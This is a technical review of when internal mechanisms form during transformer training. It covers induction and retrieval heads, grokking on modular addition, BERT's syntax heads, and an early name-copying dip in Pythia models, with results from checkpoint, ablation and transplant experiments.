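b × c × (1 − a × b × c)

If all three start at 0.1, a improves at a rate of about 0.01, because increasing a hardly reduces the loss while b and c are small. As all three grow, each speeds up the others, and the loss falls suddenly. If b and c are already 1, the rate for a starts at 0.9 and declines smoothly, with no wait and no sudden fall in loss. Clamping can therefore show whether a part is actually several parts that depend on one another. If it is, learning it will still involve a wait and a sudden fall, even with everything else in place.

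Supplying the previous-token head's attention pattern made little difference. Supplying the head's complete output shortened the transition from about 200,000 training iterations to about 75,000, but the transition was still abrupt. Supplying everything except the final copying of the label made the learning curve smooth. These and other combinations suggested three parts: marking each token with its predecessor, matching the current token to a mark, and copying the result to the output. Earlier explanations had focused on the first two because copying seemed easy.

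The data determined which part delayed the transition. Adding more kinds of characters made matching take longer to learn, and adding more possible labels made copying take much longer, but neither change slowed the other part. Both changes delayed the complete mechanism, so the loss curve alone couldn't have shown which part caused the delay. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models in the same way, by making copying harder. Nobody has shown this directly in a language model, and their task is much simpler than predicting text.

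The same study shows why removing heads one at a time can be misleading. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other barely affected it. A researcher might conclude from this that none of the heads mattered, but the strongest head alone reached 98 percent accuracy, as did the other seven together.

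The extra heads did speed up training. When the team allowed only one second-layer head from the start, the model still solved the task whichever head they chose, but the transition came later.

### Why the change is abrupt

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, offer another explanation, which concerns the previous-token head alone. They analyzed a one-layer network whose task is to output the previous token at every position. They used Bayesian statistics to work out which attention pattern is most probable given a certain number of training examples. The probability of a pattern G is proportional to

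e^(−S(G))

where S is low for patterns that fit the data and that many different settings of the weights can produce. The symmetry of the task lets them describe the pattern with two numbers, one for attention spread evenly over the sequence and one for attention to the previous token.

With softmax attention, S has two low points, one at nearly even attention and the other at a previous-token head. With little data, the first is lower. The second drops as data grows, and the two are equal at about 300 training sequences in the paper's example. Beyond that, the most probable pattern jumps from the first to the second without passing through the patterns in between. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, such as melting ice.

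With linear attention, a simpler variant without the softmax, the theory predicts no such jump to the previous-token pattern. Instead, the network first learns to attend evenly to the whole sequence, then gradually shifts toward the previous token. Lavie and colleagues confirmed the difference by sampling from the probability distribution and by training networks with Adam.

The theory describes how the result depends on the amount of training data, not how it changes from step to step. The two are related in pretraining because the model sees new text at every step, but the theory doesn't predict a step number. It also doesn't establish whether an optimizer will find the most probable pattern.

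The two explanations are compatible. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the transition remained abrupt even when the previous-token head was complete from the start, so that head can't be the only cause. The theory gives reason to think that learning the head could also be abrupt. Interacting parts develop gradually before the loss falls, so a researcher with suitable measures might see the change coming, whereas a jump between two valleys might come with less warning.

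### The heads change after they form

Xu shows that tracking a finished model's induction heads back through training misses heads that did induction earlier but stopped before the end. Xu tested every head at ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and at eight checkpoints of OLMoE, which activates only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

In all three models, the set of induction heads changed between the first checkpoint that had any and the final one. Only about a third of the heads in either set were in both. In Pythia, one of the two strongest early heads fell from a ratio of 164 to about 50, while another head that had shown no sign of induction early on reached 113. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. OLMo 1B gained induction heads and lost none.

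Ablations showed that some of the heads that lost the pattern had also stopped contributing. Removing three such heads from Pythia lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint but had no measurable effect at the end of training. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that give most of their attention to the first token whatever the text.

In OLMoE, removing the head that fell from 156 to 1 still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end of training, from a total of only about 4 to 5 percent. The head had begun to attend from each token to that token's earlier occurrence, which also helps to continue a repeated sequence. A test that looks only for attention to the token after the earlier occurrence misses this contribution.

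Xu had one run of each model, so the individual changes would probably differ with another seed. But the results show that a model can gain an ability long before all its final heads form. Pythia 1B had a strong induction head by step 1,000, and the last of its final induction heads formed sometime between steps 10,000 and 38,000.

Most of OLMo 1B's attention sinks formed after its first induction heads. The model had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but sinks made up only 7 percent of its heads at 117 billion. At the next checkpoint Xu examined, at 264 billion, they made up 70 percent. It is therefore misleading to describe a single phase change in attention for a model of this kind.

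### From copying tokens to matching classes

Few-shot learning seems to use a more general form of the induction mechanism. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and then give the model a new sentence to label. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the activation at its label. About ninety heads in the upper layers then match the class of the new sentence to these stored classes and copy the corresponding label.

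The two groups play the same roles as the previous-token head and the induction head, but they match classes rather than identical tokens. A third group gates the copying, allowing it once a label has appeared twice, and a fourth counteracts a preference for the most recent label.

The effect is spread over many heads. None of the twenty that write the marks accounts for more than 5 percent of it, and removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. Scoring the single best head works well for dating induction heads, but it would be a poor way to tell when this circuit forms. The usual prefix-matching test could also miss many of the heads, because it uses random tokens, which have no class.

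Gao and Gao also trained a small transformer from scratch on this kind of task. It developed the same parts, except that the gate formed only when training penalized copying where the model should not copy. The gate therefore does not form automatically with the rest of the circuit, and there is no reason to assume that it will form at the same time in every model.

### A jump after two trillion tokens

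Retrieval heads, another kind of copying head, may increase in number much later. They copy a specific fact from far back in a long text. To find them, researchers hide a fact, such as a secret passphrase, in thousands of tokens of unrelated text, ask the model for it, and record which heads attend to it when the model answers. Unlike induction heads, which respond to a repeated token, retrieval heads respond to what is being asked for, although one head could do both.

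Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, from 84 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens. The count stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens and then rose about 3.5-fold, to between 300 and 449. Induction heads in models of this kind begin to form much earlier, after roughly 1 billion tokens. A schedule that saved often only during the first few thousand steps would have very few checkpoints from the later rise in retrieval heads.

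In the finished model, removing the 87 heads that Bayram identified lowered accuracy on the task from 100 percent to zero, while removing 87 random heads had no effect.

The evidence for the jump is weaker. It comes from one run, with checkpoints about 86 billion tokens apart on average, so the rise could have been gradual from step to step. Bayram also counts a head if its strongest attention falls on the passphrase in more than 10 percent of tests, and many heads could cross that threshold together after improving slowly.

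Bayram found 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the finished model, far fewer than at the checkpoints after the jump. Either later training removed most of those heads, or differences in the test changed the count by about as much as the jump did. Plotting individual heads' scores around 2 trillion tokens, using the same test at every checkpoint, would show whether new heads formed or existing ones crossed the threshold.

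## Modular addition and BERT's syntax heads: internal change before visible change

A behaviour can appear suddenly even when the mechanism behind it has been forming for some time. Two controlled studies used checkpoints to show this. One followed a small transformer as it learned to add numbers, and the other followed BERT, an early Google language model, as it learned from ordinary English text.

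### A network that generalizes late

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks trained on arithmetic could get every training example right but fail on all others, then start getting the others right after much more training. They called this grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Each training step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch, or pass through the training data. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 percent, but accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000.

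This network has about 227,000 weights, so storage was no obstacle to studying it. Saving 32-bit copies of them from all 40,000 epochs of the run would take only 36 GB.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. It places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees. The hour at 60 degrees is 2, which is 9 + 5 modulo 12.

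The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and its attention heads and MLP layer combine them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle. The last layers then give each possible answer c a logit proportional to

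cos(w(a + b − c))

This has its highest value, 1, when c is the correct sum. In the clock example, the answer 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87, and 8 scores −1.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency leaves some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss considerably, and removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent.

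### Restricted and excluded loss

This analysis gave Nanda and colleagues two measures to apply to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the part of the logits that comes from adding angles at the key frequencies. It falls once the circuit can add on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing the five key ones hardly affects them. A high excluded loss therefore means the network now relies on the circuit even for pairs it had memorized.

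The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses hardly changed while the circuit formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the circuit's formation during this period to weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1 percent per step in their run. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient updates would lose 63 percent of its size in 1,000 steps. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorization needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the network did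 not grok.

Test accuracy stayed low during circuit formation because the memorized part of the network interfered. Like the circuit, the memorized part favours the right answer on training pairs, but on unseen pairs its scores are unrelated to the sum. Suppose, for simplicity, that on an unseen pair the circuit adds g to the logit of the right answer and memorization adds 8 to the logit of a wrong one. If g grows steadily from 0 to 10, the network gets the pair wrong for the first four fifths of that time and right afterwards. When many pairs cross this point together, accuracy jumps. The interference also shrinks during cleanup, which speeds up the crossing. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that accuracy computed from the key frequencies alone rose before ordinary test accuracy did.

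Restricted loss signals that grokking is coming but doesn't predict when. In five runs with different seeds, memorization always ended by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Restricted and excluded loss also require the key frequencies, which differ between seeds and which researchers learn from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest. A team could log that during training only if it already knew that the network would add by rotating angles.

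### Later tests of the explanation

The timing depends heavily on the training setup. *ExPLAIND* (2025) trained a transformer on the same task with different settings. The transformer fitted the training pairs by about step 800 and reached 100 percent test accuracy at step 1,939. At that step, the network in the 2023 study had barely begun to form its circuit. The general order of the phases seems more stable, as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also found a memorization phase followed by two phases of generalization.

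Several studies support the role of weight size. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulated a network whose training loss was exactly zero throughout, so only the shrinking of its weights drove any change. The network still arranged the numbers in circles and generalized after about 1,000 steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts a longer delay when memorizing needs much larger weights than generalizing. Modulo 97, memorizing multiplication took larger weights than memorizing addition, and the delay was about 3.5 times as long. The theory also predicts no grokking without this difference in weight size. None appeared in 15 runs on a task that lacks the difference, which is to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones.

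*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another successful prediction. Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between the memorizing and generalizing solutions under weight decay. From this, they predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on too little data.

However, grokking may not always require memorization. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a late, abrupt drop in test error in networks that had no memorizing solution, and suggests that "grokking" may cover several different phenomena. The three phases describe modular addition well, but they may not apply to every case of late generalization.

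Generalization may not last either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained networks for much longer and found that test accuracy fell substantially long after grokking. A save schedule that ends when test accuracy levels off would miss the drop.

### Heads that follow grammar

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. In grammar, a word's parent is the word it depends on. In "the tired dog slept", "dog" is the parent of "tired" and "slept" is the parent of "dog". Earlier research had found attention heads in BERT that specialize in one kind of link between a word and its parent, such as the link between an adjective and its noun. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls this specialization syntactic attention structure. The researchers trained BERT from scratch with three seeds to find out when the structure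 forms and whether the model needs it to learn grammar.

To measure the structure, they ran each checkpoint on newspaper text with labelled grammatical links. For each kind of link, they picked the attention head that found it best and counted how often the strongest attention connected a word to its grammatical parent. The share of parents found this way is the attachment score.

The researchers measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, "These patients do respect themselves" is correct and "These patients do respect himself" is not. For each sentence, they hid one word at a time and added up the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. They counted a pair as correct if the grammatical sentence scored higher. Random guessing would get 50 percent of pairs right.

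They dated each change to the step t at which the curve f turned upward most sharply, meaning the step with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. The loss fell steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every run. The attachment score shot up at the start of this fall and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy turned upward later, while the loss was still falling.

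MultiBERTs, an existing set of BERT runs, includes checkpoints for five seeds, but they were too far apart to show this sequence. By the step-20,000 checkpoint, the attachment score had already risen and levelled off, and most of the improvement in grammar seemed to have happened too.

### Suppressing the structure during training

The order of events suggests that the heads help the model learn grammar, but across all 25 finished MultiBERTs seeds, models with higher attachment scores were no better at grammar. The structure might be irrelevant, or every finished model might have enough of it.

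Chen and colleagues therefore trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

L = L(hidden words) + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers all grammatically linked pairs of words, and γ(i, j) is the strongest attention between words i and j in any head. A positive λ penalizes this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds, and its loss columns exclude the extra term.

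| Syntactic attention structure | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made both the loss and the grammar scores worse, and neither measure showed a clear sudden rise. The model still did better than guessing, so it learned some grammar another way. Promoting the structure raised the loss even more and brought no clear gain in grammar, so the model needs some of this structure but doesn't benefit from being pushed towards more.

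Suppression also revealed a competing strategy. With the structure blocked, the loss began to fall quickly around step 6,000, much earlier than usual, apparently because the model was learning to use more distant words. If Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty before this drop, the syntax heads formed sooner and more strongly than in an ordinary run. If they waited until well after it, the attachment score never made its usual jump. Lifting the penalty during the drop gave the worst models. Briefly suppressed models had a slight advantage when measured at step 100,000, but it had disappeared by step 300,000.

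Watching an ordinary training run can't rule out that some third change causes both the structure and the improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues changed when the structure formed, and the improvement in grammar still came after it. Ablating the heads in a finished model could not have settled whether a third change caused both.

The penalty may have had side effects, though. Linked words are often close together, and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general, which could by itself harm their performance on grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be a pattern closely related to the one they measured.

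### Does the suddenness come from the metric?

Steady improvement can look sudden if the test gives no credit for partial success. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which examines abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, then

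accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets a five-token answer entirely right 3 percent of the time at p = 0.5, 33 percent at p = 0.8 and 77 percent at p = 0.95. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead of whole-answer accuracy, the sudden improvement became gradual. More than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The study compares models of different sizes, but the same calculation applies to checkpoints.

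The objection is only partly right for modular addition. The sudden rise in accuracy did hide gradual change, but switching to a continuous metric, the usual remedy, would not have revealed it. Test loss gives partial credit, but it also stayed high for thousands of epochs before dropping. Restricted loss showed the progress because it separates the circuit from the memorized answers.

For BERT, Chen and colleagues tested the objection directly. Instead of counting how often the strongest attention connected a word to its parent, they measured how much attention the correct link received. Instead of counting correct BLiMP pairs, they used

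p / (p + p′)

where p and p′ are the relative probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. The sharp changes remained. They also remained when the team plotted the results against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps, so a burst of unusually large updates does not explain them.

The main evidence for a sudden change is the shape of the curves, and the spacing between checkpoints limits how much detail the curves can show. The formula for dating a change is weaker evidence, because it selects a step even on a perfectly smooth curve. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that better training settings might make the change less abrupt.

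A continuous metric can also be misleading. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. The score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, even though neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

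### More updates or more text?

At each later checkpoint of an ordinary run, a model has received more updates and been trained on more text. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the two in *Attention Head Specialization* by training a smaller version of BERT on fixed datasets of between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences, always for 10,000 updates. The models went through the smallest dataset 2,560 times and the largest about 43 times.

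The attachment score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. Models trained on too little text overfitted it early and never showed the sudden drop in loss that came with the syntax heads. Every run had the same number of updates, so updates alone can't produce the heads. The four most common kinds of link all appeared at about the same dataset size.

Catteau and colleagues explain this with a simplified attention model that they can solve mathematically. Early in training, the match m between the heads and a pattern in the data grows as

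m(t) = m(0) · e^(Ct)

where t is training time and C depends on the shape of the loss at the start. Growing from 0.001 to 0.01 takes exactly as long as growing from 0.01 to 0.1, but on an ordinary plot only the second stretch is visible. Plotting an early score on a logarithmic scale can therefore reveal growth that otherwise looks like a sudden start.

In an idealized limit, C determines both how long the heads take to specialize and how much data they need, so a sudden change during training may reflect a threshold in the amount of data. In this theory, the match grows continuously from zero once the amount of data passes that threshold.

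The BERT experiment fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because a true phase transition in this sense exists only in the limit of infinitely large models and datasets. The threshold also moved with the learning rate, partly because Catteau and colleagues measured each run at its checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They add that other sudden changes may come from the training process alone, with no corresponding threshold in data.

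### From toy tasks to language models

Modular addition shows that a mechanism can form while the training and test losses are nearly flat. It is much weaker evidence of when or how often this happens in language models, because the network had one rule to learn and trained on the same few thousand pairs 40,000 times, while the deduplicated Pythia models went through their text only about one and a half times.

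The gap between training and test performance depends on scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained the network on more of the pairs, the gap vanished, though both losses still fell sharply after a while. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also reports that the gap vanishes with more data for addition modulo 97. Language models trained mostly on new text are closer to this data-rich case. They can learn abruptly, as the formation of induction heads shows, without first fitting the training data and failing on everything else.

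The form of the circuit may not carry over either. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with different learning rules perform the same periodic computation, but it involves a small part of some networks and nearly all of others. Circuit size varied little between seeds, so agreement across seeds doesn't show that the task requires a particular circuit. The method of adding angles does extend beyond transformers that read number tokens, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a model that generates images.

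Longer training does not always lead to generalization. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations. Its accuracy on familiar kinds of problems levelled off near 98 percent, but its accuracy on the held-out combination of 5 and 7 stayed at zero.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for delayed generalization in language models with 35 to 130 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 2,000 steps. They divided BLiMP pairs by whether the phrase that decides the answer had appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80 percent accuracy later on the pairs whose phrase had not appeared. Random divisions of the same sizes rarely produced such a long delay.

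The team kept only the five kinds where it could measure a transition and the delay was statistically significant, so they were not a random sample. Phrases that appear in the text also tend to contain words that are more common, and a model may learn them sooner for that reason alone. The team also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had begun to get the pair right.

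Muckatira and colleagues also found that a few heads came to attend more to the word that determines the correct form. They compared step 100 with the step at which accuracy on the unseen phrases reached 80 percent, so this result doesn't show whether the attention changed before the grammar improved. Measuring attention at the checkpoints in between could show which came first.

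## A temporary name-copying mechanism in Pythia

For a period early in training, a group of attention heads in Pythia models pushes them towards a wrong answer, unlike BERT's syntax heads and the modular addition circuit, which helped the finished models get the right answers. The finished Pythia models show little trace of this effect. Dahiya and Blondin found it in an already closely studied task, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

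### How GPT-2 small picks the name

Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A model can solve it by finding the name that appears only once. Researchers usually measure performance with the logit difference,

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. LD equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so 0 means no preference and a negative value means that the model prefers John.

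In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average LD of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. They traced this preference to 26 attention heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced the output it sent to particular later components with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, then measured how far LD fell.

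At the second "John", several heads attend back to the first "John" or to the word after it, and record where the name appeared before. Some of these are induction heads, which here signal a repetition instead of predicting the next word. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this record. They pass it to three name mover heads, which copy whichever name they attend to. The record steers the name movers away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

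When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other attention heads with averages, the 26 heads kept 87 percent of the original LD. The account is still incomplete, since a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal had very different effects on the circuit and the full model, with gaps of up to 3.09 in LD. Removing all three name movers lowered LD by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over the copying.

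### The same steps with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed this circuit and three others through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80 percent of the model's performance on a task.

The heads in these circuits kept changing. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens (roughly step 1,900) and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion (roughly step 14,300). Performance held steady because other heads compensated.

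To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues examined each link in the name circuit separately. For the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, for example, they computed

effect of removing the S-inhibition heads ÷ effect of removing all heads that influence the name movers

A sharp fall in this ratio would mean that unidentified heads had taken over the task. The ratios stayed fairly level in all models from 160M to 2.8B, generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the output. So the models kept solving the task in roughly the same steps, even as the heads performing those steps changed. But where the ratio is just above 50 percent, unidentified heads could still contribute a lot.

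Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that appeared earlier in the text, have different effects in Pythia and GPT-2 small, and this difference matters for the dip. In GPT-2 small they make the right answer less likely, but in Pythia they make it more likely, because they mostly lower the score of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues ran these tests only on checkpoints where all types of head had appeared. They considered circuits from earlier checkpoints, where performance is poor, "generally not meaningful". Dahiya and Blondin studied those earlier checkpoints.

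### Worse than guessing

Dahiya and Blondin counted an answer as correct if the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Pythia-160M started close to that, fell to 31.7 percent at step 2,000, and later rose to nearly 100 percent. The 410M model had its lowest score, 29.3 percent, at the same step, and the 1B model reached 36.3 percent at step 1,000.

The 160M model got better at predicting text in general during this time. Its loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

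At the lowest point of the dip, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 percent and the right name 1.2 percent. On almost 99 percent of the prompts, its most likely next token was neither name. The dip therefore reflects a consistent preference for the repeated name over the right one when both were unlikely.

The preference appears across training runs and sets of sentences. Accuracy fell below 50 percent in all nine PolyPythias runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested at this size, including the six that separate data order from initial weights. The lowest scores ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 percent and averaged 27.7 percent. In the released 160M model, accuracy was 34.2 percent with new names and sentence templates. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar, it was 2.9 percent. The same checkpoint scored lowest on both the set of names used to choose it and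 a different set used to measure it.

### Disrupting the second mention

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model with those from the sentence in which Alice gives the drink. At step 2,000, this raised the average LD from −0.753 to +0.200, so the right name now scored higher on average. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered LD from +3.790 to −0.333.

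The activation from "Alice" encodes a new name, which might have caused the change. As a control, the researchers replaced the activation with a random vector of the same length, which encodes no name. They also tried random vectors at other positions.

| Activation replaced in Pythia-160M | Change in LD at step 2,000 | Change in LD at end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", with the one for "Alice" | +0.95 | −4.12 |
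| Second "John", with a random vector | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First "John", with a random vector | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| "Mary", with a random vector | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| The word after the first "John", with a random vector | −0.82 | −4.45 |

The random vector had almost the same effect as Alice's activation, so the improvement comes from disrupting the second mention, not from inserting another name. The second mention is also the only position where the effect changes sign. Early in training, the information there makes the model more likely to predict John, but by the end the model relies on it to rule John out.

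This test replaces everything the model has computed at that word, so it can't show which information lowers accuracy. The name's repetition was an obvious candidate. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026), an earlier workshop paper on the dip, reports that a linear probe could detect the repetition at this position with 99 percent accuracy during the dip, but a probe reached about 89 percent even on a model with random weights. When Dahiya and Blondin removed the direction that separates repeated from unrepeated names, the model's accuracy at step 2,000 fell from 31.7 to 29.0 percent. Removing four times as much lowered it to 23.0 percent. The model represents the repetition, but this direction isn't what pushes it towards John.

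### Heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the attention heads causing the harm. They replaced the output of one head at a time and selected the heads whose replacement made the right name more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to John and to an unrelated third name. This gave 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model.

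They then tested each group on new names and sentence templates. At the last word of each prompt, they replaced the output of every selected head with its average over separate prompts that had no repeated name. They averaged over many names because an output from a single prompt could have inserted that prompt's name.

The replacement raised LD by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model, 0.38 in the 1B model and 0.18 in a separately trained 160M model. All four 95 percent intervals were above zero. The right name also gained relative to the stronger of John and the unrelated name in all four models, but the gain was clearly above zero only in the released 160M and 410M models.

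To test whether any heads that attend to names would have the same effect, the researchers built 200 control groups for the released 160M model from heads in the same layers with similar attention and output. On a common set of prompts, replacing the selected heads raised LD by 1.09, while replacing the control groups changed it by between −0.02 and +0.06.

Another experiment tested whether the selected heads copy a name or favour John for some other reason. It kept the sentence the same but replaced these heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a sentence that had a different name there. In the released 160M model, John's logit fell by 2.0 and the other name's rose by 2.3, which is good evidence that the heads copy the name supplied to them.

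### The head that later suppresses the name

The finished models solve the task partly by lowering the repeated name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that contributed most by replacing each head's output in the finished model with its average and measuring the fall in LD. In the 160M model, the largest fall came from replacing head 9 in layer 8. At the last word, this head gives 93 percent of its attention to the second "John", and its output lowers John's logit directly. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads instead affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend.

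At step 2,000, this head gave the second "John" less than 1 percent of its attention and had almost no direct effect on John's logit. By step 3,000, when performance was recovering, its attention to that token had risen to 85 percent. The copying heads were therefore already hurting performance while the head that later counteracted them was barely active.

Timing alone doesn't show that a missing suppressor caused the wrong preference. The researchers therefore copied the head's weights from the finished model into the same head at the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy, and left the rest of that early model unchanged. They measured how much of the eventual improvement this recovered:

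share recovered = (LD after transplant − LD before) / (LD at end of training − LD before)

For the 160M model, this is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or 35 percent.

| Model | LD at lowest accuracy | LD after transplant | LD at end of training | Share recovered | Accuracy after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35% | 69% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 68% | 89% |
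| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 41% | 81% |

Transplanting one head was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered between −5 and 11 percent, so importing trained weights doesn't help by itself. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the 160M model well below 50 percent, so the head had to learn a different computation rather than just produce a stronger output.

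The head accounts for only part of the later performance. Replacing it in the finished 160M model lowered LD from 3.79 to 1.13, but accuracy was still 78 percent. In the 410M model, transplanting the suppressor together with eight heads that promote the right name raised the share recovered from 68 to 88 percent.

### Why they trained another 160M model

The released checkpoints are too far apart to show how these changes unfolded. The 160M model's true low point could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000, and could be lower than 31.7 percent. The suppressing head's attention rose from 1 to 85 percent between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, but the rise might have taken 50 steps or nearly all 1,000.

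This is why Dahiya and Blondin trained their own 160M model with a checkpoint every 50 steps. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850.

That doesn't correct the released model's date, because the two runs differ in more than how often they were saved. The new run used another seed and lasted 10,000 steps instead of 143,000. If its learning rate followed a cosine curve over the whole run, it had already fallen by nearly a fifth at step 2,850, when the released model's rate would still have been close to its peak. According to the model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, the new run's loss differed from that of the released deduplicated model by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 on. The runs were thus quite different shortly before the dip, and the change may well have come later in the new one.

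The new run is more useful for dating the two mechanisms within a single model. The copying heads were already reliably harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint in that comparison, so they may have become harmful sooner. A group of 15 suppressing heads, chosen from the end of the run, became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. By then the new run was saving a checkpoint every 200 steps, still five times as often as the released run. In the released 160M model, the copying heads also became harmful before the suppressing heads became helpful.

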